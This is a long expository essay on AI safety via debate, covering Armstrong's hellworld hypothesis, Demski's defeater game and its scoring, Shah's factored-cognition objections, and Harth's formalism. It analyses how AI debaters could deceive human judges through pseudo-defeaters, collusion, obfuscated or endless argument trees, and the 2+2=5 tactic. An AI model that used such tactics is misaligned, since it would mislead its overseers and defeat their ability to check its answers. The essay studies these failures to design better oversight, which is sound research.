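The argument begins with a worry about a powerful system that searches for the plan a human judge will rate highest. The judge cannot examine everything, so the winning plan may look excellent wherever the judge checks and be terrible elsewhere. This is a severe case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A perfect computer model of the judge would not help, because it would share the judge's blind spots.

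Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asked how bad such a blind spot could be. A "hellworld" is a world of very low value by human standards, and Armstrong asked whether one could be bad in a way that nobody could explain to a human. This seems possible at first, because humans can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and fewer still without their values changing. Nothing guarantees that all the worlds beyond that limit are good.

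Armstrong then imagined a trustworthy AI that always speaks to increase its listener's understanding. A world is hellish only if it violates human values, and those values must come from humans by some procedure, such as finding constant values or reconciling conflicting ones. The AI could therefore at least say which value the world violates and how the procedure arrived at it. If even this were impossible, Armstrong found it hard to see how the world could violate *human* values at all.

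This became known as the "no indescribable hellworlds" hypothesis. It rests on the meaning of the word "values", not on evidence from actual cases, and Demski called it neither clearly true nor clearly false. A commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* suggested bad art as a possible counterexample, since a viewer may know that a painting is bad without being able to say why in formal terms.

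If the hypothesis holds, a judge with a reliable source of explanations could avoid the worst plans. Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could build an AI trustworthy enough to provide these explanations. Demski wanted to get them from systems that nobody trusts. Rewarding an AI for arguing against plans is not enough, because it would learn to talk the judge out of good plans too, and the reward would not distinguish real defeaters from fake ones.

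Demski therefore made the same assumption about arguments. If an argument is bad, someone can give a defeater that explains what is bad about it. This applies to a bad argument against a plan, a bad argument against that argument, and so on. Demski's reasoning was the same as Armstrong's, that it is unclear what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could ever explain. Demski used "dishonest" to describe a manipulative argument, one that looks valid to a person on first reading but is bad.

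The extension requires more than the original hypothesis does. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that the flaw must have a description simple enough for a human to understand, and that the human must also be able to see that the description fits the argument. For example, a judge may understand what it means to divide by zero and still be unable to tell whether a long derivation does it. Armstrong's reasoning supports only the claim that such a description exists.

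Another commenter noted that a debater also needs a reason to bring up the explanation. If the question is whether to enact a policy, an opponent can object that the policy would cause unacceptable harm. But if the question is only how much the policy would improve some measure, the debaters may answer correctly without mentioning the harm.

### The game and the kitten

The rules are short.

1. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn the debate may end at random. It also ends when neither debater has more to say.
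2. The judge evaluates each new statement at once, on the assumption that nothing will defeat it.
3. A debater whose statement seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, earns 0.

In Demski's example, the user has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the user may soon have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking a box of donuts to work every day until the money runs out, so that everyone will like the user. The judge finds this convincing, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that the user's friend Sally would take the kitten, and that the people at work are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge agrees again, the scores move the other way, and the second AI concedes.

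Both AIs finish on −1, although the kitten proposal has survived. The points are meant to make a statement worth making only if it is likely to survive, not to name a winner. If the second AI had foreseen the reply about Sally, it would have done better to concede at once, and both would have finished on 0.

Scores accumulate in Demski's game, whereas in the game of Irving and colleagues the judge picks a winner at the end. This is the main difference between them. In the earlier game, a debater caught in a lie is already losing and may as well attack everything the honest debater says, however slim the chance of success. In Demski's game, the same debater can still lose more points with each new lie, so the incentives stay the same throughout the debate, whatever happened on earlier turns.

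The random ending serves a similar purpose. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question posted in July 2020, Demski noted that debaters who know which turn is last can use it to make a claim that nobody can attack. One turn earlier, they can make a claim that nobody could defeat in a single reply. If the chance of ending is the same after every turn, each statement faces the same expected scrutiny.

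### Why being defeated costs two points

Let $p$ be the probability that the debate ends after any given turn. Suppose a debater answers the previous argument with a lie that convinces the judge, and suppose the opponent always refutes lies when it gets a turn. The lie earns 1 point immediately. With probability $1-p$ the debate continues, and the liar then loses $L$ points. On average the lie is worth

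$$1 - (1-p)L$$

With a penalty of $L = 2$, the average score for a lie is $2p - 1$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, a lie loses 0.8 points on average. Conceding scores 0, so a debater with nothing true left to say should concede.

With a penalty of $L = 1$, the lie gains $p$ points on average, or 0.1 points at the same 10% chance of ending. The gain is always positive because the liar at worst loses the point it has just gained, and sometimes the debate ends before that happens. The smaller penalty would make the game zero-sum, but a debater who had run out of honest replies would always do slightly better by lying than by conceding, which is why Demski gave up zero-sum scoring.

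With the larger penalty and a small $p$, honesty is an equilibrium. If both debaters use only honest defeaters and concede when they have none, neither can gain by starting to lie, because the other would refute the lie at once. The argument also relies on honest arguments never having honest defeaters, an assumption that Demski later said should have been explicit.

Debates at this equilibrium are very short because the opening debater gives a good proposal and the other, having no honest objection, concedes. This makes training difficult, since an observer cannot tell from a quick concession whether the debaters have become honest or have merely learned to avoid risk. The system also gets little practice at the later turns, although the method depends on its skill at defeating dishonest objections.

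### When a lie can answer the truth

In the calculation above, every lie is defeated and every true statement stands, but a fallible judge makes both outcomes less certain. A debater may answer a true objection with a pseudo-defeater, a bad argument that convinces the judge at first. Demski assumes that the pseudo-defeater has a defeater too, but the honest debater has already lost 2 points by the time it can reply.

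Let $r$ be the probability that the opponent, if it gets a turn, convincingly answers a statement that has just scored. The statement is worth $1 - 2(1-p)r$ on average. A true objection and a lie with the same $r$ are worth the same, so the scoring favours honesty only to the extent that opponents can answer lies more easily than truths. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, the values are as follows.

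| Chance that the opponent convincingly answers | Average value, penalty of 2 | Average value, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| 70% | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Suppose the first debater opens with a lie, the second knows a sound objection, and the first would find a convincing but dishonest reply to it 70% of the time. Objecting then loses 0.26 points on average, so the honest debater does better to say nothing, and the lie loses no points. The honest debater could answer the dishonest reply, but at the same odds that answer would also lose points on average. Objecting breaks even when the chance of a convincing dishonest reply is $1/(2(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance of a sudden ending. That is about 56% here, and it approaches one half as $p$ shrinks. With a penalty of 1 point instead of 2, the honest debater would still object. The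 second penalty point therefore deters honest objections by the same mechanism that deters lies.

Demski had made a rougher estimate of these odds that allowed for the chance that the judge rejects a true objection. An honest debater should object only if its objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's dishonest reply. A debater considering an attack on a true statement faces the same ratio, but the opponent can then reply honestly. Demski thought the odds somewhat favoured truth. If judges can tell truth from lies fairly well, debaters will be afraid to lie, honest objections will become safer, and lying will become riskier still.

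The same feedback can also encourage lying. Where lies are hard to refute, few debaters will risk trying, and liars will have little to fear. A general argument for honesty can't rely on average difficulty, because a dishonest debater can choose the lies that are easiest to defend. Demski noted that such an argument would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation. When Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of alignment research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised the case of the silent honest debater in the comments, Demski agreed that it was "really bad". The chance of a dishonest reply would have to be below 50% in all cases, which is a demanding condition.

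If a pseudo-defeater is always available, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a debater can gain 1 point whenever it likes by making its opponent lose 2. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, either debater can resign to stop the losses. A debater that does not know whether its opponent is honest has good reason to resign early, which makes it hard to design training that leads to the honest equilibrium.

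### The case for zero-sum scoring

Most earlier work assumed zero-sum scoring. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), for instance, defines a debate game as zero-sum. Vojtech Kovarik explicitly defended this scoring in 2020, in a passage that Demski quotes. Kovarik also saw debate as a way to catch hidden flaws in answers and in the objections to them, but concluded that any departure from strict opposition between the debaters would probably break the method.

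Kovarik gives the example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's argument that is hard to explain. Mentioning the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater should mention it. But if the designers discourage muddled debates by making both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to keep quiet, and the judge never hears about the flaw. More generally, whenever the debaters' total reward can vary, they have to weigh exposing each other's errors against protecting that total.

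The general point applies to Demski's game, even though the game does not penalise confusion. Each successful defeater adds 1 point and removes 2, so the debaters' joint score falls by 1. If neither debater ever objects, their joint score stays at 0, the highest it can be after any opening. Demski granted that the criticism mattered away from the honest equilibrium.

On deliberate collusion, however, Demski thought critics were treating the training process too much like a person. Because the judge scores every statement immediately, designers can train the debaters *myopically*, rewarding each statement only for the judge's reaction to it and for how the very next statement affects it. A system trained this way learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because it is never rewarded for cooperating now to benefit later. The exception would be a system that developed its own goals during training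 and colluded to pursue them, a case Demski left to other safety methods. Myopic training addresses only collusion over many turns, so it doesn't stop the silent debater in the table above, which looks ahead only to the next reply.

Demski also saw an advantage in letting both debaters do well. As Demski understood the usual game, the first debater gives the best answer and the second must find a plausible lie. If a tool could look inside a neural network and detect when it was computing how to mislead people, designers would want to penalise that, but in the usual game the penalty might stop the second debater from learning its role. In Demski's game, the penalty could apply to both debaters. The advantage disappears if the rules force the second debater to offer its own answer before conceding, because when the first answer is very good, the second debater may have to lie.

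Zero-sum debate probably does not need one side to lie. Vanessa Kosoy had questioned this need in July, in answer to Demski's question about judging. If the judge splits the reward between two equally good answers, both debaters can give the true one. Demski worried that the system would learn nothing once the debaters gave identical answers, which might happen long before the answers were any good. Kosoy replied that a reward of 0, on a scale from −1 to +1, still gives a learning system an incentive to look for something better.

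### Shah's objection

Shah doubted that the new scoring was needed. If every dishonest argument has a defeater and the debaters can find it, an honest debater can always answer a lie, and a judge who decides at the end should side with the honest debater. Demski replied that a losing debater would not stop. It would produce one pseudo-defeater after another, the honest debater would refute each one, and whoever spoke last would win. A 50% chance of winning is better than a certain loss, so the losing debater has an incentive to continue.

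Shah pointed out that this stalemate depends on how often honest arguments have convincing dishonest answers. If every line of objections leads to an honest statement with no convincing dishonest answer, and the debate is long enough to reach it, the honest debater has the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. If most lines end this way but some never do, honesty is usually the better strategy, though a dishonest one may sometimes do equally well.

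In the worst case, every argument, honest or not, has a convincing defeater. Shah argued that no scoring rule that relies on the judge can then make honesty the only equilibrium. Under Demski's assumptions, honest arguments stand out in the game because, at least sometimes, nobody can defeat them. If that is never true, honest and dishonest statements get the same reactions from the judge and earn the same scores, so any honest strategy has an equivalent that is sometimes dishonest. Shah expected such a game to settle into either the first debater saying something and the second conceding, or the debaters defeating each other's statements until time runs out.

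Demski agreed and added a note conceding that the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring. The penalty of 2 was meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But a debater can do that only if convincing lies never run out, and in that case no scores can single out the honest equilibrium. If lies do run out, or are hard to find, the dishonest debater must stop anyway. Demski concluded that circumstances would have to be "pretty weird" for the +1/−2 rule to be useful. The derivation is still correct if an opponent always refutes lies, but it does not show that this happens.

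The two also disagreed about Shah's proposal that a line of defeaters amounts to a tree of subquestions that a human could check. They disagreed, too, about the case of a debater who argues that 2+2 is 5 without disputing any step of the argument that it is 4.

### Whether lies are harder to find

After the concession, the essay's case for debate depends on how training works. Demski was willing to suppose that for any statement, some string of words would persuade a human against it, since there is no strong reason to think that people are immune to manipulation. But a debater has to find a convincing lie before it can use one. If honest defeaters are easier to find, a system in training will discover them sooner, and its early attempts at lying will be clumsy enough for its opponent to expose.

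Demski described the hope as a basin. Training adjusts a neural network in many small steps and keeps the changes that raise its score. A small step towards lying produces a bad lie, which loses points, so training pushes the system back towards honesty. To profit from lying, the debater would have to learn to lie well in a single step. This would not stop perfectly rational players, because they would already know every plausible lie.

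Shah agreed that someone could defend debate in this way, but Demski came away less confident in it than before. The essay had argued in terms of equilibrium, which requires that misleading answers not exist, to support the weaker claim that they are hard to find. That claim depends on details of training that would be difficult to establish in advance. Shah made the related point that good arguments must at least sometimes lack a convincing defeater, unless the system gets information from outside the debate about which arguments are good. Demski saw the problem but was not sure that the assumption was safe.

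Some commenters doubted that lies would be harder to find. One observed that explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. This commenter imagined a student with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who must take a mathematical test in a week. The student has two superintelligent tutors, one who wants the student to score well and one who wants the student to fail, and does not know which is which. The commenter expected a poor result, because a few well-chosen half-truths can undo a fragile understanding. Another commenter imagined a ten-minute argument, a twenty-minute rebuttal, a forty-minute answer to that, and so on, each convincing when the judge hears it. In both stories honest replies exist, but the judge cannot absorb them or recognise them as final. Both are thought experiments, and it would take evidence to show how often real questions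 behave this way.

### Surviving one reply and surviving a whole debate

In the comments, Demski separated two things that people might mean by an honest statement.

- A statement is **a-honest** if no single a-honest reply would make the listener stop believing it.
- A statement is **b-honest** if the listener would still believe it after a b-honest debate of many steps.

Suppose a debater proposes a short route through a list of cities and states its length. If one of the distances is wrong, the opponent can point to it and the judge can check it, so a-honesty covers this kind of claim. If the debater instead states the sum of a very long list of numbers, an opponent who disputes the total needs many rounds of halving, as with the primes, and its first reply is another claim that the judge cannot check. A judge who expects only a-honesty can believe the stated length of the route but has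 no good reason to believe the total.

Demski thought a-honesty would be easier to train than b-honesty. With a-honesty, false opening statements would lose points as soon as honest replies became fairly common, so the openings would improve first, then the replies to them, and so on. With b-honesty, a statement on any turn is reliable only if the debaters would handle all the later turns properly. Debaters who do not yet narrow a dispute down to its error get no reward for starting to do so, and may instead learn subtle arguments that hide the inconsistency better.

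Debate rules had dealt with this by telling judges to assume that at least one debater is honest. Demski had already questioned that instruction in *How should AI debate be judged?*, which considers a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Early in training, the judge can't trust a debater's total for half of a list, because the opponent may not be skilled enough to expose a false one. A judge who gives an honest opinion will therefore ignore the total, and the debater will not learn to split the list. Late in training, the judge knows that the first debater can choose the best answer and usually does. In an imagined exchange, that debater says the list adds up to 92 and refuses to support the claim. The second says it adds up to 91, the sum of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie and wins because the judge expects the first debater to be right.

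Treating every unanswered claim as true, as judges of school debates often do, would reward whoever speaks last. Christiano suggested instead that if $N$ rounds remain and nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of $N$ rounds. If no rounds remain, the judge should use its own best guess. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from making one. How much a judge can infer from that remained an open question.

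By December, Demski wanted judges to be able to give their honest opinion throughout training, without ever having to treat answers as honest when most were not. In terms of the 2018 analogy, a judge who weighs each claim on its merits can handle only problems in NP, like the route, whose answers have short explanations. The extra rounds correct the judge's mistakes but do not extend the method to PSPACE.

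A commenter defended the usual instruction to assume that one debater is honest. The commenter argued that this does not mean believing everything by default, because the judge relies only on claims that the other debater does not challenge. The commenter added that without this assumption, debates about long computations would nearly always fail, because a few false claims are enough to spoil a large tree. Demski replied that the proposal covered only problems with short explanations.

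For longer ones, Demski suggested improving the judge in stages. Designers would train debaters until they were confident of a-honesty, then freeze that version and let the judge consult it while they trained the next. The judge could then verify more statements and recognise subtler defeaters, so a single reply could settle harder questions. The debaters might become dishonest for a while each time the judge changed. Demski also did not claim to know how to train even the first a-honest version.

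## Turning a chain of defeaters into a tree the judge can check

Demski designed the defeater game so that nobody would have to split a claim into parts. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah argued that the game still involves splitting, because a line of defeaters amounts to a tree of subquestions that a human could check one node at a time. If Shah were right, Demski's assumption about bad arguments would be at least as strong as the one Demski wanted to avoid.

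### Two versions of factored cognition

Shah began by separating two hypotheses.

- **Strong Factored Cognition.** For any question, a human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one.
- **Weak Factored Cognition.** For any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of decompositions that supports this answer. A human can verify the answer at each leaf. At every other node, a human can verify the answer by assuming that the answers just below it are correct, and never verifies a wrong answer when they are.

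The strong version requires the human to find the tree, while the weak version only requires the human to check a tree that someone else supplies. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of essays that put these ideas into mathematical form, and one of its examples shows how large the gap between finding and checking can be. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, one shows how to construct a prime outside any finite set of primes. Many people who could follow this proof would never think to ask for such a construction. There may be no gap for a multiplication such as 987 × 123, because a person working out the answer would split the problem the same way as a person explaining it.

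A human with unlimited time could find the tree by trying every possible tree, so whether the weak version implies the strong version depends on how much computation the human is allowed. Harth gives a toy case in which only one of many explanations is simple enough to use, and the human can look at a hundred of them, chosen at random. If there are a million explanations, the human has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the simple one.

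Iterated amplification and HCH both need the strong version. Iterated amplification is a training method related to debate, in which a human splits a question, passes the parts to the current AI system and combines the replies, and the next system learns from the result. HCH is an imaginary arrangement that some researchers use as a standard for very good answers. A person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can consult further people in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise notes that in such recursive methods, the human at first has to combine the subanswers.

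Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be able to find the tree, which shifts work from the human to the AI systems. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Barnes described one debater as having the tree in its head while the other walks down it, looking for a flawed leaf.

### Shah's construction

Shah took Demski's assumption that every dishonest argument has a defeater, and also assumed that the debaters can find it. Shah's procedure builds a tree from a question and an answer A as follows.

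1. If the human can evaluate the question directly, the tree is a single leaf containing A.
2. Otherwise, ask for the best defeater of A. If the opponent concedes, record "none" and stop.
3. If there is a best defeater, call it B. The human checks that B would defeat A if nobody answered B.
4. Ask for the best defeater of B, and call it C. The human checks that C would defeat B if nobody answered C.
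5. Ask whether C *fully* defeats B, meaning that it still does so after every further objection. To show that the answer is "yes", go back to step 1 with this as the new question.

If C fully defeats B, then B does not fully defeat A, and A stands.

The holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, in which the answer is Bali, illustrates the procedure. Their example ends with the expedited passport service. Suppose the opponent then says the passport office has no appointments left this month, the proponent replies that one has opened up for tomorrow morning, and the opponent concedes. The procedure goes through its steps three times.

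| Pass | Question | Answer | How the judge treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the best defeater of "Bali"? | The passport will not arrive in time | Accepts on trust |
| 1 | Does this defeat "Bali"? | Yes | Checks |
| 1 | What is the best defeater of the passport objection? | Expedited service takes two weeks | Accepts on trust |
| 1 | Does this defeat the passport objection? | Yes | Checks |
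| 2 | What is the best defeater of "expedited service"? | There are no appointments | Accepts on trust |
| 2 | Does this defeat "expedited service"? | Yes | Checks |
| 2 | What is the best defeater of "no appointments"? | One is free tomorrow | Accepts on trust |
| 2 | Does this defeat "no appointments"? | Yes | Checks |
| 3 | What is the best defeater of "one is free tomorrow"? | None | Accepts on trust |

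The judge combines these answers from the bottom up. Nothing defeats the free appointment, so it fully defeats "no appointments". The expedited service therefore survives and fully defeats the passport objection, and Bali stands. The judge has checked four small questions and accepted five answers on trust. If no appointment had come free, the procedure would have found no reply at step 4 of the second pass and produced no tree for Bali.

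The marking rule for defeater trees gives the same result, since an unbranched line with four defeaters leaves its root standing. But the marking rule covers all the defeaters of each node, while Shah's procedure follows only one. A single standing defeater is enough to defeat an argument, so it matters which one the debater names. In the picnic tree with seven arguments, the picnic is off because the forecast is for a different town. If a debater instead names the park closure as the best defeater, the next step is the reply that the closure notice is last year's. Nothing defeats that reply, so the procedure gives the wrong result, that the picnic should go ahead.

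The choice of reply matters less, because any undefeated reply will do. Demski saw no need for the word "best", since a defeater either works or does not, and Shah agreed that "any defeater" would be enough. Dropping "best" is harmless for replies, but the judge still needs some assurance that the debaters have not left out an objection that works.

### Why an honest first player wins

In Shah's argument, the construction was supposed to derive Weak Factored Cognition from Demski's assumption. A separate proof then shows that, given Weak Factored Cognition, a zero-sum debate rewards honesty when the players take turns and can continue for as long as they like.

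Suppose the right answer has a finite tree that the judge can verify, and the first player knows this tree. The first player states the answer together with the subanswers just below it. The opponent must dispute one of these or concede. If the opponent disputes one, the first player defends it with the subanswers below it, and so on. Each new dispute moves further down the tree, which is finite, so the opponent must eventually concede or dispute a leaf. If the opponent disputes a leaf, the judge verifies it and the first player wins.

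A player who always wins cannot gain by changing strategy, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first player. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob can challenge an honest Alice's counts four times, and then he has only one number left to dispute.

If both players move at the same time, an honest player wins at least half the time. No strategy can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium there too. When the players take turns, the proof gives the second player no reason to be honest, because it loses to a true answer whether it is honest or not. Shah expected it to try whatever offered some chance of success. Users could still rely on the first player's answer.

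*Debate is efficient with your time* proves a formal result by a similar descent through a circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, each with two inputs. One debater claims that the circuit outputs 0, and the other that it outputs 1. If the last gate is an AND gate, it outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so the first debater points to such an input. That input comes from an OR gate, which outputs 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1, so the second debater points to one. They continue down to a single bit of the circuit's input, which the judge looks up. Whoever is right about the output can always point truthfully. The judge reads at most one bit more than the number of layers, which is 21 bits for a circuit with 20 layers and up to about a million gates. The proof does not have to assume that the argument ends or that the opponent stays on the subject, because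 the circuit is finite and the debaters can only point to inputs.

### The same condition in Harth's formalism

Shah noticed during the exchange that Harth's essays had derived Weak Factored Cognition as the condition for honesty to be an equilibrium in a slightly different game. In Harth's idealised debate, the first player gives an answer and a list of statements that explain it. The last statement is always that the others imply the answer, so anyone who rejects the answer must reject something in the list. The second player points to one statement, and the first player either explains it with a new list or ends the debate. The first player must end the debate after finitely many turns, and wins only if the judge can verify the statement at which it ended.

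Let $d(s)$ be the difficulty of verifying statement $s$, scaled so that the judge can manage anything up to 1. The first player prepares a tree $T$ of explanations, and the second player picks the hardest path through it. The first player can therefore win with a true answer exactly when

$$\min_{T}\; \max_{p \in T}\; d(p) \le 1$$

where $p$ is a path and $d(p)$ is the difficulty of its final statement.

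Harth then describes the same set of answers without mentioning the players. Let $D_0$ contain every statement that the judge can verify directly. Let $D_1$ contain these and every statement that has an explanation made up only of statements in $D_0$, and build $D_2$, $D_3$ and so on in the same way. By induction, trees with at most $k$ levels below the root handle exactly the statements in $D_k$. A true answer can win if and only if it belongs to one of these sets.

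The theorem does not rule out that a lie can win too. Harth therefore also assumes that every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement. A perfect second player can then point to a falsehood on every turn, and a liar wins only if the judge mistakes a false final statement for a true one. The theorem depends on perfect play. A weaker first player might miss the best explanation of a true answer, and a weaker second player might miss the most doubtful statement. Harth did not know whether these errors would balance out.

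### What the construction and the proof assume

Shah's proof that the honest first player wins depends on five assumptions.

1. The right answer has a finite tree whose leaves the judge can verify.
2. The judge never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers, and treats claims that nobody disputes as true.
3. The honest debater can find the tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how this can fail when a dishonest debater splits an easy problem into intractable ones.
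4. The opponent must dispute a subclaim or concede, which Demski denied.
5. The debate can go on until it reaches a leaf.

The construction is supposed to supply the first of these. To do so, it needs four assumptions of its own.

1. Every dishonest argument has a defeater, and the debaters can find it.
2. Every objection to a correct answer is a dishonest argument.
3. Every line of defeaters comes to an end.
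4. The judge accepts on trust that the debaters have named the best defeater, or that there is none.

The existence of defeaters does not guarantee that every line of argument ends. A bad objection B has a defeater C, but C may have a convincing defeater of its own, and if this continues forever, the procedure never finishes. Shah acknowledged that the argument needs some assumption to ensure termination, and said that Weak Factored Cognition should probably require a finite tree. Demski worried about dishonest debaters using non-terminating argument trees, in which each subclaim rests on further subclaims and none is ever simple enough to check. Every step in such a tree may look flawless. Harth's game excludes these trees by requiring the first player to stop.

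### Accepting the best defeater on trust

Demski objected that the construction does not meet the definition of Weak Factored Cognition, which requires that a human can verify every leaf. To verify that B is the best defeater of A, a human would have to know that no better one exists, which means knowing how perfect debaters would play.

Shah answered that these leaves are true under optimal play, which occurs at equilibrium. When Demski asked how a human could verify that, Shah wrote out a modified hypothesis called Special-Tree Weak Factored Cognition. In this version, each node above the leaves has exactly one leaf asking for the best defeater. The human judge accepts that leaf's answer automatically but must be able to verify everything else.

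In Demski's view, this gives the human an oracle, an infallible source of answers about optimal play. Demski granted that the idea made some sense, because a human with a debate system already at equilibrium does have such an oracle. But relying on one makes the argument much less useful for training. Before the debaters play well, the judge has no reason to trust them to name the best defeater, and a tree built on a weak objection looks just as complete as a sound tree.

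### Plato's lunch

Demski's next objection was that a true answer may have no convincing argument in its favour. Suppose someone asks what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, and the true answer is fish, but no argument could establish this today. If a debater answers "fish", the opponent can object that nothing supports the claim. This objection is good, so it has no defeater, and the procedure fails at step 4, even though Weak Factored Cognition implies that every question with a correct answer has a tree.

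Demski thought Shah had confused answers with arguments. The assumption that bad arguments have defeaters does not imply that every true answer has a good argument for it. If a debater only states an answer, the opponent can fairly object that no reason was given.

Shah agreed that debate would not produce the answer "fish" and apologised for using "correct" in a confusing way. The AI systems would have no reason to believe "fish" either, so the answer to hope for is "nobody can tell" or a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If an opponent disputed this, Shah would challenge them to give a better answer, and they would fail. If the debaters play optimally, that failure is evidence that there is no better answer available.

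Shah suggested defining the right answer either as the one people would want from an AI system if they knew everything it knows, or as the one they would justifiably believe after long reflection. These definitions differ when a system knows something it cannot justify to humans, but Shah set such cases aside.

### Problems whose answers need long explanations

Demski then gave a counterexample that does not depend on missing evidence. Any sensible definition of a correct answer should include the answers an ideal HCH would give. Demski supposed that HCH could solve PSPACE problems by spreading the work over an enormous tree of people, but saw no reason to think the defeater game could solve them.

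The sum of a very long list of numbers is again an example. If one side gives the correct total, the opponent can object that the judge has no reason to believe it. No short reply can give the judge a reason, so the objection stands and the correct answer loses.

One could try to avoid this by defining a dishonest argument as one without a supporting tree of decompositions. Demski thought this definition would make the assumption about defeaters implausibly strong, because someone would have to be able to point out any flaw in any tree in a single step. In complexity terms, that is like assuming PSPACE equals NP.

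Shah replied that the construction sets no limit on the depth of the tree. Some questions might need chains of defeaters longer than any polynomial in the size of the question, but their trees would still exist. Shah's reply deals with the size of the tree, but not with cases where an objection to a true answer has no defeater.

### What each side conceded

Shah had been using another definition throughout and eventually recognised this. Under that definition, an honest answer is one that people can justify with arguments that eventually have no defeaters. The construction is plausible under this definition, which assumes from the start that the answer survives its objections. Shah still found it an interesting theoretical exercise but agreed that the definition does not match reality. According to Demski's summary of the exchange, Shah conceded that the assumption about defeaters does not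 seem to imply Weak Factored Cognition.

Demski made concessions too, accepting the case for the new scoring rule and agreeing that the honest first player wins if the debate has to continue on that player's claims. Demski also accepted the construction for questions whose answers have an honest argument with enough information to convince a human. These questions are like those in NP, so this leaves a much weaker form of factored cognition.

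Because the construction fails, Demski's assumption remains independent of Weak Factored Cognition, which was the essay's aim. If someone can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument, some form of debate might prevent manipulation even for questions that no one can break into checkable parts. But this defence of debate cannot use the proof about the honest first player, because that proof needs the tree.

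### When the debate has to end

Real debates have limited length, and the proof needs as many rounds as the tree has levels. With a limit of $N$ rounds, the proof works only if every question has a verifiable tree of depth at most $N$, which Shah thought was presumably false. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the number of primes below $2^{100}$ and can halve the range only ten times. They end with different counts for a range of $2^{90}$ numbers, and the judge cannot check either count, although the honest debater has a finite tree that would resolve the disagreement after 90 more halvings.

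Cross-examination offers a way round the limit. A commenter who had worked on the 2019 debate rules suggested that each debater could commit to a whole tree, and the opponent could then point to its weakest node or to a part that never reaches a leaf. *Debate is efficient with your time* calculates how much the judge has to read in such a scheme. If one debater commits to the output of every gate in a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the gate the other debater disputes and three to check it. But the first debater has to write out about a million values. The commenter also warned that very large trees require debaters with unlimited computing power. With ordinary debaters, debate probably could not supervise anything beyond NP, because of obfuscated arguments.

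Even without cross-examination, a limit on the debate's length does not make every long or endless argument dangerous. The same commenter argued that an answer with a tree short enough for the debate will beat any answer with only longer trees. Honest debaters lose their advantage when the debaters know something that no short enough argument can establish. This reasoning assumes that the debate follows the honest debater's short tree down to a leaf, but a dishonest debater would rather it followed an endless tree of their own.

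## Objecting without answering the opponent's argument

Shah's proof that an honest first player wins assumes that the opponent must either dispute one of that player's subclaims or concede. Demski pointed out that a debater can instead leave the other side's reasoning alone and argue for a different conclusion, which Demski called objecting "by other means".

### Two arguments about 2+2

In Demski's example, a user asks what 2+2 is. Player 1, who is honest, answers 4 and supports this with three claims: 2−1=1, 2+1=3 and 1+3=4. Player 1 has moved 1 from the first number to the second. This leaves the total unchanged, so if the three claims are true, 2+2 must be 4.

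Player 2 answers that 2+2=5. It argues that 2+3=6 and that 3 is one more than 2, so 2+2 must be one less than 6. Player 1 asks which of its own three claims is wrong, and Player 2 says it doesn't know. Player 2 says that Player 1's argument may rest on a huge tree that would take a long time to examine, but that Player 2's own argument shows there is a mistake somewhere in it. Player 2 then asks Player 1 which of Player 2's claims is wrong.

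To see why this is hard to settle, suppose the judge can only add or subtract 1. The judge can check all three of Player 1's claims, the last by adding 1 to 3. The judge can also check Player 2's claims that 3 is one more than 2 and that 5 is one less than 6, but not that 2+3=6. Player 1 can answer Player 2's question by pointing to 2+3=6. Player 2 then defends it as before, arguing that 2+4=7 and 4 is one more than 3, so 2+3 is one less than 7. If Player 1 disputes 2+4=7, Player 2 cites 2+5=8, and so on without end.

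At every stage, Player 2 makes a claim of the form

$$2 + n = n + 3$$

and supports it with the next claim of the same form,

$$2 + (n+1) = n + 4.$$

The second equation implies the first for every $n$, so each step in Player 2's reasoning is valid even though all the sums are false. To expose the error, someone has to check one of the sums directly, but Player 2 always replaces the disputed sum with another that the judge can't do.

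A proof by induction needs a starting case and a rule for getting from each number to the next. Player 2 has only the rule, that adding 1 to the second number adds 1 to the total. This rule holds whether one is adding 2 or adding 3, so it cannot reveal that Player 2 has confused them. The starting case would reveal the confusion, but Player 2's argument moves away from it, towards larger numbers.

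The tactic would not work on sums this small, because the judge could read Player 1's whole argument at once. Player 1 could also apply Player 2's rule in the other direction to show that if 2+2 were 5, then 2+1 would be 4, which the judge can see is false. The tactic is more dangerous when the honest argument is a large tree and the judge has time for only one branch. The judge then depends on the opponent to choose a branch by disputing something in it, and sees only the top of the tree if the opponent disputes nothing.

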